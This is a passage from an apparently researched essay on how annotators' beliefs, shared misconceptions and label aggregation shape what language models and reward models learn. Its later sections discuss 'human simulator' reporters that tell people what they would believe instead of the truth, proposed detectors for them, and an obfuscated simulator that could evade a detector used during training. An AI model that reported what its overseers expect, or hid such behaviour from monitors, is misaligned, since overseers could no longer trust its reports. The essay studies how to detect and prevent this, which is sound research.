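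The researchers then trained two small language models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, to imitate each annotator's labels and explanations. In one version, all four annotators shared one set of trainable weights, and the prompt named the annotator. In the other, each annotator had a separate set. The table shows how often the model's label matched the annotator's, and the probability a classifier assigned to the right annotator given a batch of the model's responses. Guessing would give a probability of 0.25.

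| Task and model | Label accuracy, shared | Label accuracy, separate | Right annotator, shared | Right annotator, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VariErr, Qwen3 | 0.632 | 0.637 | 0.312 | 0.845 |
| VariErr, Llama 3.2 | 0.575 | 0.512 | 0.256 | 0.909 |
| R2, Qwen3 | 0.443 | 0.450 | 0.800 | 0.929 |
| R2, Llama 3.2 | 0.385 | 0.450 | 0.305 | 0.963 |

On VariErr, the shared version of Qwen3 predicted labels as well as the separate one, but its imitations of the four annotators were hard to tell apart. The shared version of Llama 3.2 predicted labels even better, but its imitations were no more recognizable than chance. The researchers suspect that shared weights learn an averaged way of responding and make little use of the annotator's name, but they didn't test this. Sharing did much less damage for Qwen3 on R2, so it doesn't always make the imitations hard to tell apart.

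Training can also exaggerate differences between annotators. The researchers then trained the models to prefer the target annotator's response over another annotator's for the same item. When they let the two responses have different labels, Llama 3.2's imitations on VariErr became slightly easier to recognize than the annotators' own writing. Qwen3's label accuracy fell from 0.64 to 0.58.

These results concern labels and explanations together, so a recognizable imitation needn't reflect a difference in belief. For example, the annotators differed in how they checked evidence and handled uncertainty, which may reflect different thresholds or different understandings of the task. A researcher interested in labels could apply the shuffling test to the heads by shuffling annotators' names among the labels on each item, retraining the model and measuring how far apart the heads still are. The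 original heads would be evidence of stable differences only if the gap between them were larger than the gap after shuffling. She should compare the heads before combining them, since averaging can hide minority predictions that they have learned, as *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) points out.

### Measuring the effect on a model's own answers

Ana's head predicts what Ana would record, so its output should change if her beliefs change. Even a direct translator could have an accurate head for Ana, so that head can't show whether labelers' beliefs affect the model's answer to "Is this claim true?" To find out, the researcher has to change the beliefs behind the training labels and see whether that answer changes. The experiment below is derived from the earlier steps.

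She randomly divides 100 annotators into ten groups of ten. Five groups, which she also picks at random, read documents that support the claims, and the other five read equally long documents that oppose them. Every group labels the same claims under the same instructions, and the annotators also state probabilities. She then trains a separate model on each group's labels, with the same starting weights and settings, and leaves the documents and the annotators' names out of the input. Finally, she asks every model about every claim and calculates, for each claim,

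difference(i) = average answer after supporting documents − average answer after opposing documents.

Suppose the supporting documents raise stated probabilities by an average of 0.25 relative to the opposing ones, and raise the models' rate of "true" answers by 0.10. The effect of belief on the models' answers is then 0.10/0.25 = 0.4. This matches the earlier examples, where the effect of belief on labels (0.8) times the effect of labels on answers (0.5) is also 0.4. Real results might not match, because the labels that the documents change may not be the ones that depend on whether Dana or Eli is assigned the claim, and because the 0.5 leaves out any effect that a label has on answers to other claims.

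The researcher should also test the models on claims that no group labeled, because a model may just repeat the label it saw for a claim in its training data. The concern about a human simulator is that it will also follow people's beliefs on new claims.

Two models trained on identical labels can give different answers because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. A number called the seed determines these choices, so the researcher can repeat each training run with several seeds. She also needs several groups of annotators, because any one group may happen to contain unusually strict or careless people. Suppose a model's answer to a claim has a standard deviation of 0.10 between seeds and 0.05 between groups that read the same documents. With 20 training runs for each kind of document, the standard errors are as follows.

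| Groups per kind of document | Seeds per group | Standard error of the difference on one claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.077 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.045 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.035 |

Each row has the same number of runs, but extra seeds can't average out chance differences in who is in a group. If hiring more annotators is affordable, it is better to use a new group for each run.

### When one label changes other answers

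Changing the label on one claim can change a model's answers to others, because all the answers depend on the same weights. Take a model with one head and a fixed encoder, and ignore the constant c. A training step on claim j changes the log-odds of answering "true" to claim i by

step size × (L(j) − p(j)) × h(i) · h(j),

where p(j) is the model's prediction before the step. The last factor is large when the encoder represents the two claims similarly. A "true" label on the claim that people use a tenth of their brains would also make the model more likely to accept that most of the brain is idle. It would have little effect on a claim about the boiling point of water.

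Guan and colleagues showed how much similar items can matter by training a network to recognize handwritten digits after replacing half the training labels with random wrong ones. Its error rate on new digits rose only from 1.01% to 2.29%. With 80% of the labels wrong, the error rate was still only 8.23%. At that level, images of a seven had the label "7" about 20% of the time and each of the other labels about 9% of the time, so the correct label was still the most common among similar images.

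Random errors cancel out in this way, but a misconception changes many related labels in the same direction. Suppose the model's probability of answering "true" to one of the 20 misconception claims is

0.2 + 0.2 × (its own label) + 0.5 × (share of the other 19 labeled "true").

If the researcher flips a separate coin for each claim's label, claims labeled "true" and claims labeled "false" have the same mix of related labels on average, and she finds an effect of 0.2. If she flips one coin for all 20, the probability is 0.9 when they are all labeled "true" and 0.2 when they are all labeled "false", an effect of 0.7. Ana's misconception changes all 20 labels together, so 0.7 is the better estimate of her belief's effect.

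For this reason, the researcher should randomize clusters of related claims. In the experiment with documents, she could pair the groups and flip a coin for each subject to decide which group in the pair reads the supporting documents. Each group would then read supporting documents on about half the subjects, so a group's general strictness wouldn't be mistaken for the documents' failure to persuade it. Randomizing clusters reduces the effective sample size, as handing out items in batches does. Labels on one subject may also affect answers on another, so closely related subjects should be in the same cluster.

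### Does knowing the annotator make a model more truthful?

Giving a model the annotator's identity helps it predict what people believe, which may seem to defeat the purpose. That objection is correct for the heads. Ana's head is a human simulator for one person, and the more accurate it becomes, the more faithfully it reproduces her misconception.

A developer can still use the heads to find claims that different people would label differently, including claims that only one person labeled, and could then check those claims against an independent source. Using the heads to answer questions is riskier. Davani and colleagues suggest that a model with several heads could adapt its predictions to different value systems, which may be reasonable for judgments of offensiveness. On factual claims, though, people like Ana would get answers that present their misconception as true.

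A truthful answer would have to come from a part of the model that doesn't depend on the annotator. One candidate is s(i), which Rodrigues and Pereira use as the answer after they train the model and remove the crowd layer. Ibrahim, Nguyen and Fu (2023) prove in *Deep Learning From Crowdsourced Labels* that, under certain conditions, this kind of training can recover both the annotators' error patterns and the correct classifier, even if each annotator labels only some of the items.

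The two partisans, Fay and Gus, show what can go wrong when such conditions fail. The model could fit all their labels if s(i) represented whether a claim favors the government and the crowd layer kept this answer for Fay and reversed it for Gus. It could fit them equally well if s(i) represented whether a claim favors the opposition. In both cases, s(i) would be unrelated to whether the claim is true. Rodrigues and Pereira warn that an overly flexible crowd layer can keep s(i) from meaningfully estimating the truth, and they assume that random or adversarial annotators are not a vast majority.

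The researcher can test s(i) with a variant of the matched experiment, using claims she has already checked. She gives misleading documents on every subject to two of the ten annotators in some groups and to four of the ten in others. The misled annotators have to be a minority because the crowd layer can learn that their labels are less reliable only by comparing them with the other annotators' labels. Suppose ordinary models accept 10% of the false claims when two annotators are misled and 25% when four are, while models with a crowd layer accept 10% and 12%. If both kinds of model still accept most of the true claims, recording who gave each label has removed most of the effect of the false beliefs on the answers.

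## What is lost when labels are merged before training?

A model with a separate head for each annotator can be trained only if the dataset records who gave each label, and many datasets don't. Developers usually collect several labels on an item and merge them into one, which is called aggregation. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) notes that ImageNet, a large collection of photographs for training image classifiers, uses majority labels. The language dataset MultiNLI uses the majority of five labels. COCO, another image dataset, marks an object as present if at least one of eight annotators saw it.

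Merged labels contain fewer careless errors, but merging removes the disagreement between annotators on the same item, which a researcher needs to study the effect of labelers' beliefs. How much of that disagreement she can recover depends on what the developer stored.

### Four ways to store the same labels

Suppose a panel of Ana, Ben and Carla labels the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains. Ana believes it and the other two don't.

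| What the developer stores | Record for this claim | What a researcher can learn about the annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | "False" | Nothing |
| Share of votes | One-third "true" | That they disagreed, but not who dissented |
| Majority label and panel members | "False" from Ana, Ben and Carla | Over many claims, how replacing a member changes the majority label |
| Every label with its annotator | "True" from Ana, "false" from Ben and Carla | The annotator effect on this claim |

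A vote share estimates what fraction of the whole pool would say "true". *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the variance of this estimate as p(1 − p)/m, where p is the pool's share and m is the number of votes. If 30% of the pool would say "true" and three people vote, the standard error is 0.26, so the estimate for a single claim is very rough. The average over many similar claims is precise. But if each claim goes to different people, an average share of one-half could mean that half the pool always says "true" and the other half never does, or that everyone is guessing.

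Panel membership can reveal a labeler's influence even after labels are merged, provided that the developer assigned panels at random. Suppose 30% of the pool holds Ana's misconception. On a claim that repeats it, replacing Ben with Ana changes the majority label only if the other two members disagree, which happens with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Panels that include Ana but not Ben will therefore get 51% of such claims wrong, and panels that include Ben but not Ana will get 9% wrong. With 20 claims for each kind of panel, the gap of 42 points has a standard error of about 13 points, so the researcher can detect Ana's influence, though it appears less than half as large as it is. If only 5% of the pool held the misconception, the gap would shrink to 9.5 points, so rare beliefs are especially hard to detect from merged labels.

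Panel membership may be nearly enough to estimate the effect of labels on a trained model. The panel can influence the model's answers only through the majority label, so it can serve as the instrument in a leniency design. If replacing Ben with Ana raises the rate of "true" majority labels by 0.42 and the model's rate of "true" answers by 0.21, the effect of the label is 0.21/0.42, or 0.5. This is a derivation, and it needs the same monotonicity assumptions as before.

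Legal scholars face a similar problem with the European Court of Justice, which doesn't publish dissenting opinions. Hofmann's *Political Conflict on the CJEU Bench?* explains that researchers have instead tried to infer judges' preferences from which judges sit in the chamber hearing a case and which judge the court puts in charge of it. The method would give a fair comparison only if the chambers heard comparable cases.

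### Why majority voting removes slips but not common beliefs

If a fraction q of a large pool holds a misconception, a panel of three random annotators gives the wrong majority label when two or three of its members hold it. The probability is

P(wrong) = 3q²(1 − q) + q³.

With q = 0.3, this is 0.189 + 0.027 = 0.216, or 21.6%. With q = 0.6, it is 0.432 + 0.216 = 0.648, or 64.8%. *To Aggregate or Not?* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) gives the same formula for annotators who err independently at rate q. The next table extends the calculation to larger panels.

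| Annotators per claim | Wrong majority label if 30% hold the misconception | Wrong majority label if 60% hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 64.8% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 68.3% |
| 25 | 1.7% | 84.6% |

Adding more votes brings the majority label closer to what most of the pool would say, which helps when most people are right and does harm when most are wrong. If everyone in the pool holds the same misconception, the majority label is always wrong, and even a complete record of the labels shows no disagreement.

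For a single claim, the formula is the same whether the errors come from slips or false beliefs. Across many claims, the results differ, because slips can occur on any claim, while a false belief affects the same claims for everyone who holds it. Suppose annotators get 12 of 100 claims wrong on average. If these errors are all slips, equally likely on every claim, a majority vote of three annotators reduces them to about four. If instead 60% of the pool holds a misconception that affects 20 claims, individuals still get 12 wrong on average, but the majority vote gets about 13 wrong. With 25 annotators per claim, the vote removes nearly all errors in the first case but gets about 17 claims wrong in the second.

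How the developer forms panels also affects what the model learns. If 30% of the pool holds the misconception and every claim gets a new panel, about four of the 20 affected claims will have the wrong majority label on average. If one panel labels all 20, there is a 21.6% chance that all of them are wrong and a 78.4% chance that none are. The expected number of errors is the same, but 20 related errors in the same direction can change a model's answers far more than four scattered ones.

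Merging can therefore make it hard again to tell a direct translator from a human simulator. When most labelers in the pool are right, the merged labels from large panels are nearly always correct, and the dissenting labels that might have helped distinguish the two are no longer in the data.

### What vote shares teach a model

Training on vote shares keeps the disagreement but doesn't make the model's answers more truthful. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) explains that vote shares are correct probabilities only if, for example, options that get 60% of the votes are right 60% of the time. Misconceptions break this condition. If 60% of annotators believe that people use only a tenth of their brains, a model that has learned the shares perfectly will give this false claim a probability of 0.6. The model's probabilities are well calibrated as forecasts of the annotators'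 votes, so it is in effect a human simulator for the whole pool.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* compares three classifiers trained on HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 online posts. Three crowdworkers labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The first classifier learned from majority labels and the second from vote shares. The third learned each of 106 annotators' labels with a separate head, and its answer came from averaging the heads' predictions. "Confidence" in the table is the average probability that a classifier gave to its answer.

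| | Majority label | Vote shares | Annotator heads, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on posts with unanimous labels | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on posts with disagreement | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts in the "offensive" category | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Confidence when wrong on posts split between hate speech and offensive | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

Keeping more information from the labels made the classifiers less confident in their mistakes, which the researchers interpret as better calibration. The drop is only partial evidence of that, because a classifier that was less confident about everything would show it too. Accuracy on disputed posts did not improve, and the version with separate heads did worst.

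The accuracy scores seem to treat the majority label as the right answer, which makes them hard to interpret on disputed posts. Suppose 70% of a pool of annotators would call a post hate speech and 30% would call it offensive. When three annotators from this pool split on the post, the majority label is "offensive" 30% of the time. A classifier that always predicted the pool's majority label would therefore score only 70% on such posts. Some of the fall in accuracy from unanimous to disputed posts may come from the small panels rather than the classifiers.

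As the researchers acknowledge, averaging the heads merges the labels again, so the experiment provides little evidence about what each head learned. An average probability of 0.5 could come from heads that all predict about 0.5 or from two groups of heads that predict opposite labels with high confidence.

Annotators in HateXplain also marked the words that justified their labels, which gives some idea of what merging removed. When two annotators disagreed over whether a post was hateful or offensive, the words they marked overlapped by more than half in 58.2% of pairs, and some pairs marked exactly the same words. This makes careless reading a less likely explanation for the disagreement, but it doesn't distinguish differences in belief from different thresholds for calling a post hateful.

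Larger panels give clearer evidence on calibration. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) uses 10,000 small photographs with about 51 human labels each. When the researchers adjusted classifiers' confidence using majority labels, the predicted probabilities still differed from those implied by the human labels by 4% to 5% on average. Methods that allowed for ambiguity reduced this error to below 2%. However, one method reduced it from 4.29% to 1.57% on one classifier using only majority labels, by assuming some ambiguity instead of measuring it. A developer who only wants less overconfident predictions may therefore not need the individual labels.

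### Merged labels as a standard for judging models

Developers also use merged labels to evaluate models. Many now ask a language model to judge which of two chatbot responses is better, and check this judge by how often it agrees with people. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) tests whether the result of this check depends on which people the developer hired. In MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of responses, two crowdworkers and two screened experts compared each pair. Among the 2,885 pairs where each group agreed internally, the two groups gave different labels on 23.6% and chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

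Jha then compared three judges with each group's majority label, on pairs where the judge gave the same answer whichever response came first.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowdworkers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points |
| Gemma-4 | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points |

All three judges agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, so a developer could make a judge look better by choosing a different reference group. In Jha's planned main analysis, which included all pairs, the gaps were modest, at 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of the three confidence intervals touched zero. The judges' sensitivity to response order was a much bigger problem, since swapping the responses reversed 24% to 45% of their decisions. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of belief, because experts and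 crowdworkers may differ in effort and taste as well as knowledge.

When Jha ranked six chatbots by each group's labels, the two rankings were identical because most of the differences canceled out in the averages. This is weak reassurance, because Jha estimates that changing the group would reorder a ranking of ten chatbots 86% of the time. There is even less reason to expect the differences to cancel out when training a reward model, because training uses the label on each pair.

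Jha could make this comparison only because MultiPref records which group gave each label. Two other datasets, HelpSteer2 and PRISM, were unusable. HelpSteer2 came as merged scores without annotator identities. In PRISM, each conversation had a single participant, so no two people rated the same item. Jha attributes both failures to discarded identities, but by the paper's own description, this explains only HelpSteer2. Even with better records, PRISM would still have had only one rater per item.

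The separate HelpSteer2 labels still existed, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released them in *Diverging Preferences*, along with the individual annotations for MultiPref, with the help of the datasets' creators. The newer HelpSteer3 also has separate votes. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses them to predict one annotator's choice from the others'. When the others all prefer the same response, the more strongly they prefer it, the more likely the remaining annotator is to agree.

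Most of the disagreement that merging hides in such datasets probably doesn't come from differences in belief. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of response pairs on which annotators clearly disagreed, and allowed each disagreement to have several causes. Differences over length played a part in 38% of the disagreements in the MultiPref sample and 44% in the HelpSteer2 sample, while errors in the responses played a part in only 14% and 24%. A researcher studying belief would want to concentrate on the disagreements involving errors.

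### Preference learning as a vote

A developer who keeps every label but discards the names may still merge the labels during training. The usual reward model gives each response a single score u and predicts that an annotator will prefer response a to response b with probability σ(u(a) − u(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). It makes the same prediction for everyone. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the annotator's identity "hidden context", meaning information that affects the labels but that the reward model doesn't receive. They prove that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, the model ranks responses by an old voting rule, the Borda count:

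Borda(a) = average, over the other responses b, of the probability that a random annotator prefers a to b.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that when the scores fit the data as well as possible, the response that wins more often on average has the higher score. Each response's average predicted chance of winning then equals its actual average, and a higher score always means a higher predicted average.

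Suppose 55% of annotators believe that people use only a tenth of their brains, and the developer collects comparisons among three responses. Every annotator prefers the better-written of two responses, but only when both give the same answer.

| Response | Rank for the 55% | Rank for the 45% | Borda count | Majority votes won against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A tenth" | 1 | 3 | 0.55 | 2 |
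| "All of it", clearly written | 2 | 1 | 0.725 | 1 |
| "All of it", badly written | 3 | 2 | 0.225 | 0 |

With every label in the training data, the clear true answer gets the highest score because it beats its badly written copy every time, even though most annotators prefer the false answer to the true one. Without that copy, the false answer would score higher, 0.55 to 0.45. With a badly written copy of the false answer instead, the false answer would lead by 0.775 to 0.45. The answer the reward model scores highest therefore depends on which alternatives the developer happened to include as well as on what annotators believe.

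Halpern and colleagues explain that taking the majority vote on each pair before training makes the model instead rank responses by how many majority votes they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. In the example, this puts the false answer first. The badly written copies would not affect the order, but the rule would always favor the answer that most people believe.

Pooling labels is harmless in some cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, except for some unusual distributions, the scores rank responses by their average value to annotators if individual deviations from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Slips may nearly meet this condition. A misconception violates it because it makes the same people value some responses more and others less.

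When the condition fails, collecting more anonymous labels doesn't help. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that no method can always recover the order of average values from anonymous comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to a wider class of preference models. It also shows that an approximate correction becomes possible if the developer can link each label to just one other label from the same person, even without knowing who that person is.

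Separate labels are useful only if the training method can represent disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary reward models on every individual label and tested whether small differences in score identified the response pairs that divided annotators. These models did slightly worse than chance, at 0.44 and 0.49 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models that predicted a range of scores for each response reached 0.62 on MultiPref and up to 0.65 on HelpSteer2. But even models that find contested responses don't necessarily identify who disagrees.

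### When merging is the better choice

A developer who wants accurate labels has good reasons to merge them. If most errors are slips, a majority vote among three annotators can reduce 12 errors to four. Merging also suits the many factual claims that have one right answer most annotators know. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues note in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) that concern about spam and inattentive annotators is a major reason for merging, and that methods which keep every opinion need another way to control quality.

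Merging labels can also protect a model from mistaken assumptions about the annotators. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) compares training on all m labels per item with training on the majority label, using a simplified mathematical model. If the training method models the annotators' errors correctly, the variance of the learned classifier falls roughly in proportion to 1/m with all the labels and 1/√m with majority labels, and only training on all the labels gives calibrated probabilities. If it models the errors incorrectly, extra labels per item stop reducing the variance when the method uses them separately, but still reduce it at the slower rate when they are merged into a majority label. The analysis assumes that all annotators judge by the same underlying rule and err independently on each item, so it doesn't cover opposed beliefs like those of Fay and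 Gus.

Wei and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion for noisy labels. They favor separate labels when errors are frequent or annotators are few, and merging otherwise. Their analysis also assumes independent errors, so it applies better to slips than to misconceptions.

Merging can also save money, because training on one label per item takes less computation than training on each label separately. Shirali and colleagues point out that individual reward models are expensive to train and store. The original labels take up very little space, so there is little financial reason to delete them, even when training uses merged labels.

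Privacy is a stronger reason for deleting them. A record of everything Ana labeled may reveal her politics or her health, and Fleisig and colleagues warn that richer data about annotators leaves them with less privacy. Replacing her name with a random code would keep her labels linked, and most of the methods here require only that. Someone who knew a few of her answers might still recognize her, so a company could restrict access to the coded labels and publish only the majority labels. It could then train on merged labels where they work better and still let a researcher study how annotators disagreed.

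## What if all annotators share the same mistake?

Comparing annotators can't reveal a mistake that all of them make. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* points out that most people think Los Angeles is west of Reno, Nevada, but it is east of Reno. If everyone a company hires makes this mistake, they will all label the claim "Los Angeles is west of Reno" as true, and a model that learns from their labels may give the same false answer no matter who labeled the claim.

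To see what a comparison between annotators leaves out, we can write each belief as a common part plus an individual deviation:

B(i, a) = b(i) + d(i, a).

Here b(i) is the pool's average belief about item i, and d(i, a) is the difference between annotator a's belief and that average. Suppose the pool has one person like Ana and nine like Ben. Ana gives the Los Angeles claim a probability of 0.95 and the others give it 0.85, so b(i) is 0.86, and d(i, a) is +0.09 for Ana and −0.01 for each of the others. Replacing Ben with Ana raises the belief behind the label by 0.10. Because b(i) cancels when one belief is subtracted from the other, the comparison can't show that the whole pool is far from the truth.

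The following table compares three models on three claims.

| Claim | Labels from Ana and Ben | Direct translator | Model that reports the pool's common belief | Model that copies whoever labeled the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is north of Madrid (true) | Both "true" | "True" | "True" | "True" |
| People use only a tenth of their brains (false) | Ana "true", Ben "false" | "False" | "False" | Depends on the annotator |
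| Los Angeles is west of Reno (false) | Both "true" | "False" | "True" | "True" |

If a researcher swaps Ana for Ben, only the copying model changes any answers. The model that reports the common belief is still wrong about Los Angeles, but it passes every test of invariance across annotators, just as the direct translator does.

Hiring more people would give a better estimate of b(i) but would not move b(i) closer to the truth. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this effect in language models instead of people. Fifteen models gave 2.5 million answers to 529 questions whose answers can only be estimated roughly. The researchers split each answer's error into the model's average error on that question and a remainder specific to the answer. For the median model, the average errors accounted for 91% of the variance.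 Combining 30 answers reduced the error by only 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, combining them would have reduced it by 74% to 79%.

The remainders were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. Someone who studied only the differences between answers to the same question would therefore see seemingly independent errors and miss the much larger shared error. Letting the models debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but barely changed the shared error.

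Thirty answers from one model are more alike than labels from 30 people, so answers from different models are a closer comparison. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59. By the standard formula, N answers whose errors have correlation ρ are as informative as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent answers. For 30 answers from different models, this gives only 1.65. The figure may be different for human annotators, but the same formula applies.

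### When the evidence can't show the truth

A map would correct the mistake about Los Angeles, but in the vault example every annotator watches the same doctored video, and nothing in it shows the theft.

Even a perfect reasoner would be wrong in this situation. Suppose an annotator lists everything that might have happened in the vault, how probable she thinks each possibility is, and what she would expect the camera to show. After watching the video, she rules out the possibilities that would have looked different and bases her answer on the rest. A flawless hack looks the same as a safe diamond, so the video can't help her choose between them. If Ana gives the hack a probability of 0.01 among the remaining possibilities and Ben gives it 0.05, they believe the diamond is there with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.95, so both record "yes" despite disagreeing slightly.

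An AI system may also represent the vault in terms that people don't use, such as the electrical state of the camera's circuits. To answer a question in English, it has to connect its own representation with people's concepts. It could do this as a direct translator, which maps the system's states to the states that people think about. It could also do this as a human simulator, which doesn't need that map because it works out which states a person would infer from the system's forecast of the video.

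The map could be very complicated, while the human simulator needs only a description of how people interpret videos. If training favors simple solutions, it may produce the simulator. This argument is not conclusive, because translating between two good models of the same world might be easy. But if it is right, the simulator would mainly reproduce the shared belief, since people interpret a video in much the same way.

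### Proposals for detecting a human simulator

Several entries in the Alignment Research Center's contest tried to detect a human simulator without relying on disagreement between people. One idea was to check how useful a reporter is for predicting humans, since a human simulator's internal computation should resemble that of a model known to predict people. A developer could train a second model to predict human behavior from the reporter's internal state, or measure how much the reporter would have to change before it predicted people well. Both tests require a task on which predicting people differs from reporting facts, such as predicting people's answers in cases that were left out of the training data because people were too unsure about them.

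Individual annotators' labels could help test whether a reporter computes what people would believe, although nobody appears to have used them for this. If it does, its internal state should help predict how annotators split on contested claims. A truthful model that had read a lot about common misconceptions might also predict these splits well, so a positive result would be a reason to investigate further rather than proof.

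The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a deliberately obfuscated human simulator. It gives the same answers as an ordinary simulator, but its internal computation is too scrambled to be useful for any other task. If simulating people is much simpler than translating, even the scrambled simulator may be simpler than the direct translator, and training could still produce it. This is most worrying if the developer uses the detector during training, because training would favor simulators that evade it. If she runs the detector only afterwards, training does not reward scrambling, so the method might work in practice.

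Another proposal was for developers to penalize a reporter whose answers change sharply when the world changes only slightly. Suppose a thief covers the camera with a screen showing a film of the diamond. Raising the screen takes him one second on his first attempt, half a second on his second, and so on, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames of the video. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same, so a direct translator gives almost the same answers about them. A human simulator reports a missing diamond on the first nine attempts and a safe one on the tenth, so it would be penalized.

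This idea would address beliefs that all annotators share, because it looks for the point where everybody starts to be wrong. But the developer needs a way to tell that two situations are similar without relying on people's judgment. The obvious choice is to compare the AI system's internal states, but these may not change smoothly as the world changes. For example, if the system stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" greatly changes the meaning even though the text barely changes.

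Other entrants suggested training many reporters, with different data or random seeds, and keeping those that agree. This has the same weakness as a pool of annotators who share an error. If training usually produces human simulators, they will agree with one another, and the method will keep them and discard any direct translator.

A proposal could win a prize by overcoming the counterexamples the Alignment Research Center had already listed, as the continuity proposal did, even if a further counterexample defeated it. The counterexamples show that none of these methods is guaranteed to work, but they don't show how often the methods would fail with real models.

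### Is passing a comparison between annotators still evidence?

If a model's answers don't depend on which annotator labeled a claim, it might seem likely that they don't depend on the annotators' common belief either. Whether this follows depends on how the model uses labels. Suppose its answer to a claim is

M = (part that depends on the facts) + β × b(i) + δ × d(i, a).

Comparisons between annotators estimate δ, but the effect of a shared error depends on β. The two are equal if the model responds to a belief in the same way whether one person or everybody holds it. In that case, finding that δ is zero also rules out an effect of shared errors. Equality is plausible for a model that learns from one label per claim and largely memorizes it.

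With many labels, individual annotators' deviations average out, but the belief they share remains. Suppose 25 people label a claim, and the model's answer is 0.9 times the share of "true" labels. Replacing one person who says "false" with one who says "true" raises the answer by 0.9/25 = 0.036, which a researcher could easily mistake for zero. Changing all 25 labels from "false" to "true" would raise it by 0.9. The researcher can guard against this mistake by replacing many annotators at once, but that won't help if the replacements share the same false belief about the claim.

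A model may also learn what most people think, either from majority labels or from text it was trained on before any labeling. In that case, δ can be almost exactly zero while β is large.

How much a pass should reassure a researcher depends on how likely she thought each kind of model was beforehand. Here is an example with invented probabilities.

| Kind of model | Probability before the test | Chance of passing | Probability after a pass |
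|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the facts | 30% | 95% | 41% |
| Follows individual annotators | 30% | 10% | 4% |
| Follows the common belief | 40% | 95% | 55% |

Passing the test nearly rules out a model that follows individual annotators. It makes a truthful model and a model that follows the annotators' common belief somewhat more likely, by the same factor, because these two pass equally often.

Giving whole groups of annotators documents that support or oppose a belief is more informative, because it shifts the belief each group shares. But the result applies only to beliefs that a document can change, and only to their effect on the model through the labels. If the model learned the same misconception from earlier training data, changing the labels may not remove it.

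### Claims with known answers and annotators with better evidence

The most direct check on shared mistakes uses claims that the whole pool of annotators gets wrong and whose answers the researcher knows from another source. These could be facts that people are known to misjudge, code with a bug she planted, or predictions whose outcomes are now known.

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), the task was to decide which of two blog posts a man wrote. The dataset records each blogger's gender, so the right answers don't depend on labelers' opinions, and language models can be much better at the task than people. Prompting a model with people's labels didn't bring out its full ability. People's mistakes may have limited the model's answers, but those mistakes may have been partly random, so the result isn't clear evidence about shared beliefs.

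Suppose a researcher collects 100 false claims that all her annotators accept, keeps them out of training, and finds that the model accepts 60 of them. The labels may not be responsible, because misleading evidence could have fooled the model and the annotators separately. To test whether the labels matter, she could correct the training labels on a random half of the topics, retrain the model, and test it on the same 100 claims. If it accepts 20% of the false claims on the corrected topics and 60% on the others, the labels account for the difference of 40 percentage points. This proposed experiment needs enough topics for the two halves to be comparable.

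Researchers can use questions with known answers to measure how strongly a model follows shared errors in general, but not to identify which of its other answers are wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič used such questions to fit a simple correction, which removed the models' overall bias but not their errors on particular questions. The claims that researchers can check may also differ from the main concern, which is claims that nobody can check.

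If all annotators share the same mistake, the researcher could give some of them evidence that the others lack, such as footage from a second camera in the vault. Suppose the second camera shows a theft that the main camera missed in 30 of 1,000 videos. She trains the model only on labels from people who saw the main camera's footage, then tests it on those 30 videos. A human simulator answers "yes, the diamond is there", while a direct translator answers "no" if the model's own information reveals the theft. If it doesn't, the direct translator will also be wrong, so the test requires videos for which the model's information does reveal the theft.

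Training on the better labels may not solve the problem. The Alignment Research Center considered a similar proposal, in which a model learns from a series of increasingly careful human judges, in the hope that it will extrapolate to the truth. The model might instead learn to imitate a judge who is somewhat better than any in the training data but still misses some kinds of tampering. In the vault, it could learn what a person with two cameras would believe, and it would then be wrong whenever a thief hacks both. Better labels are still worth having, but the researcher should keep some evidence, such as a third camera, out of training so that she can test the result.

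Adding AI judges to the pool is a cheaper way to look for different opinions, but they may share mistakes too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, which makes them about as informative as 3.5 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations among more accurate models, so using better judges may not solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues recommend using trusted examples to choose a voting method before applying it to new data.

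### Models trained to repeat one person's mistakes

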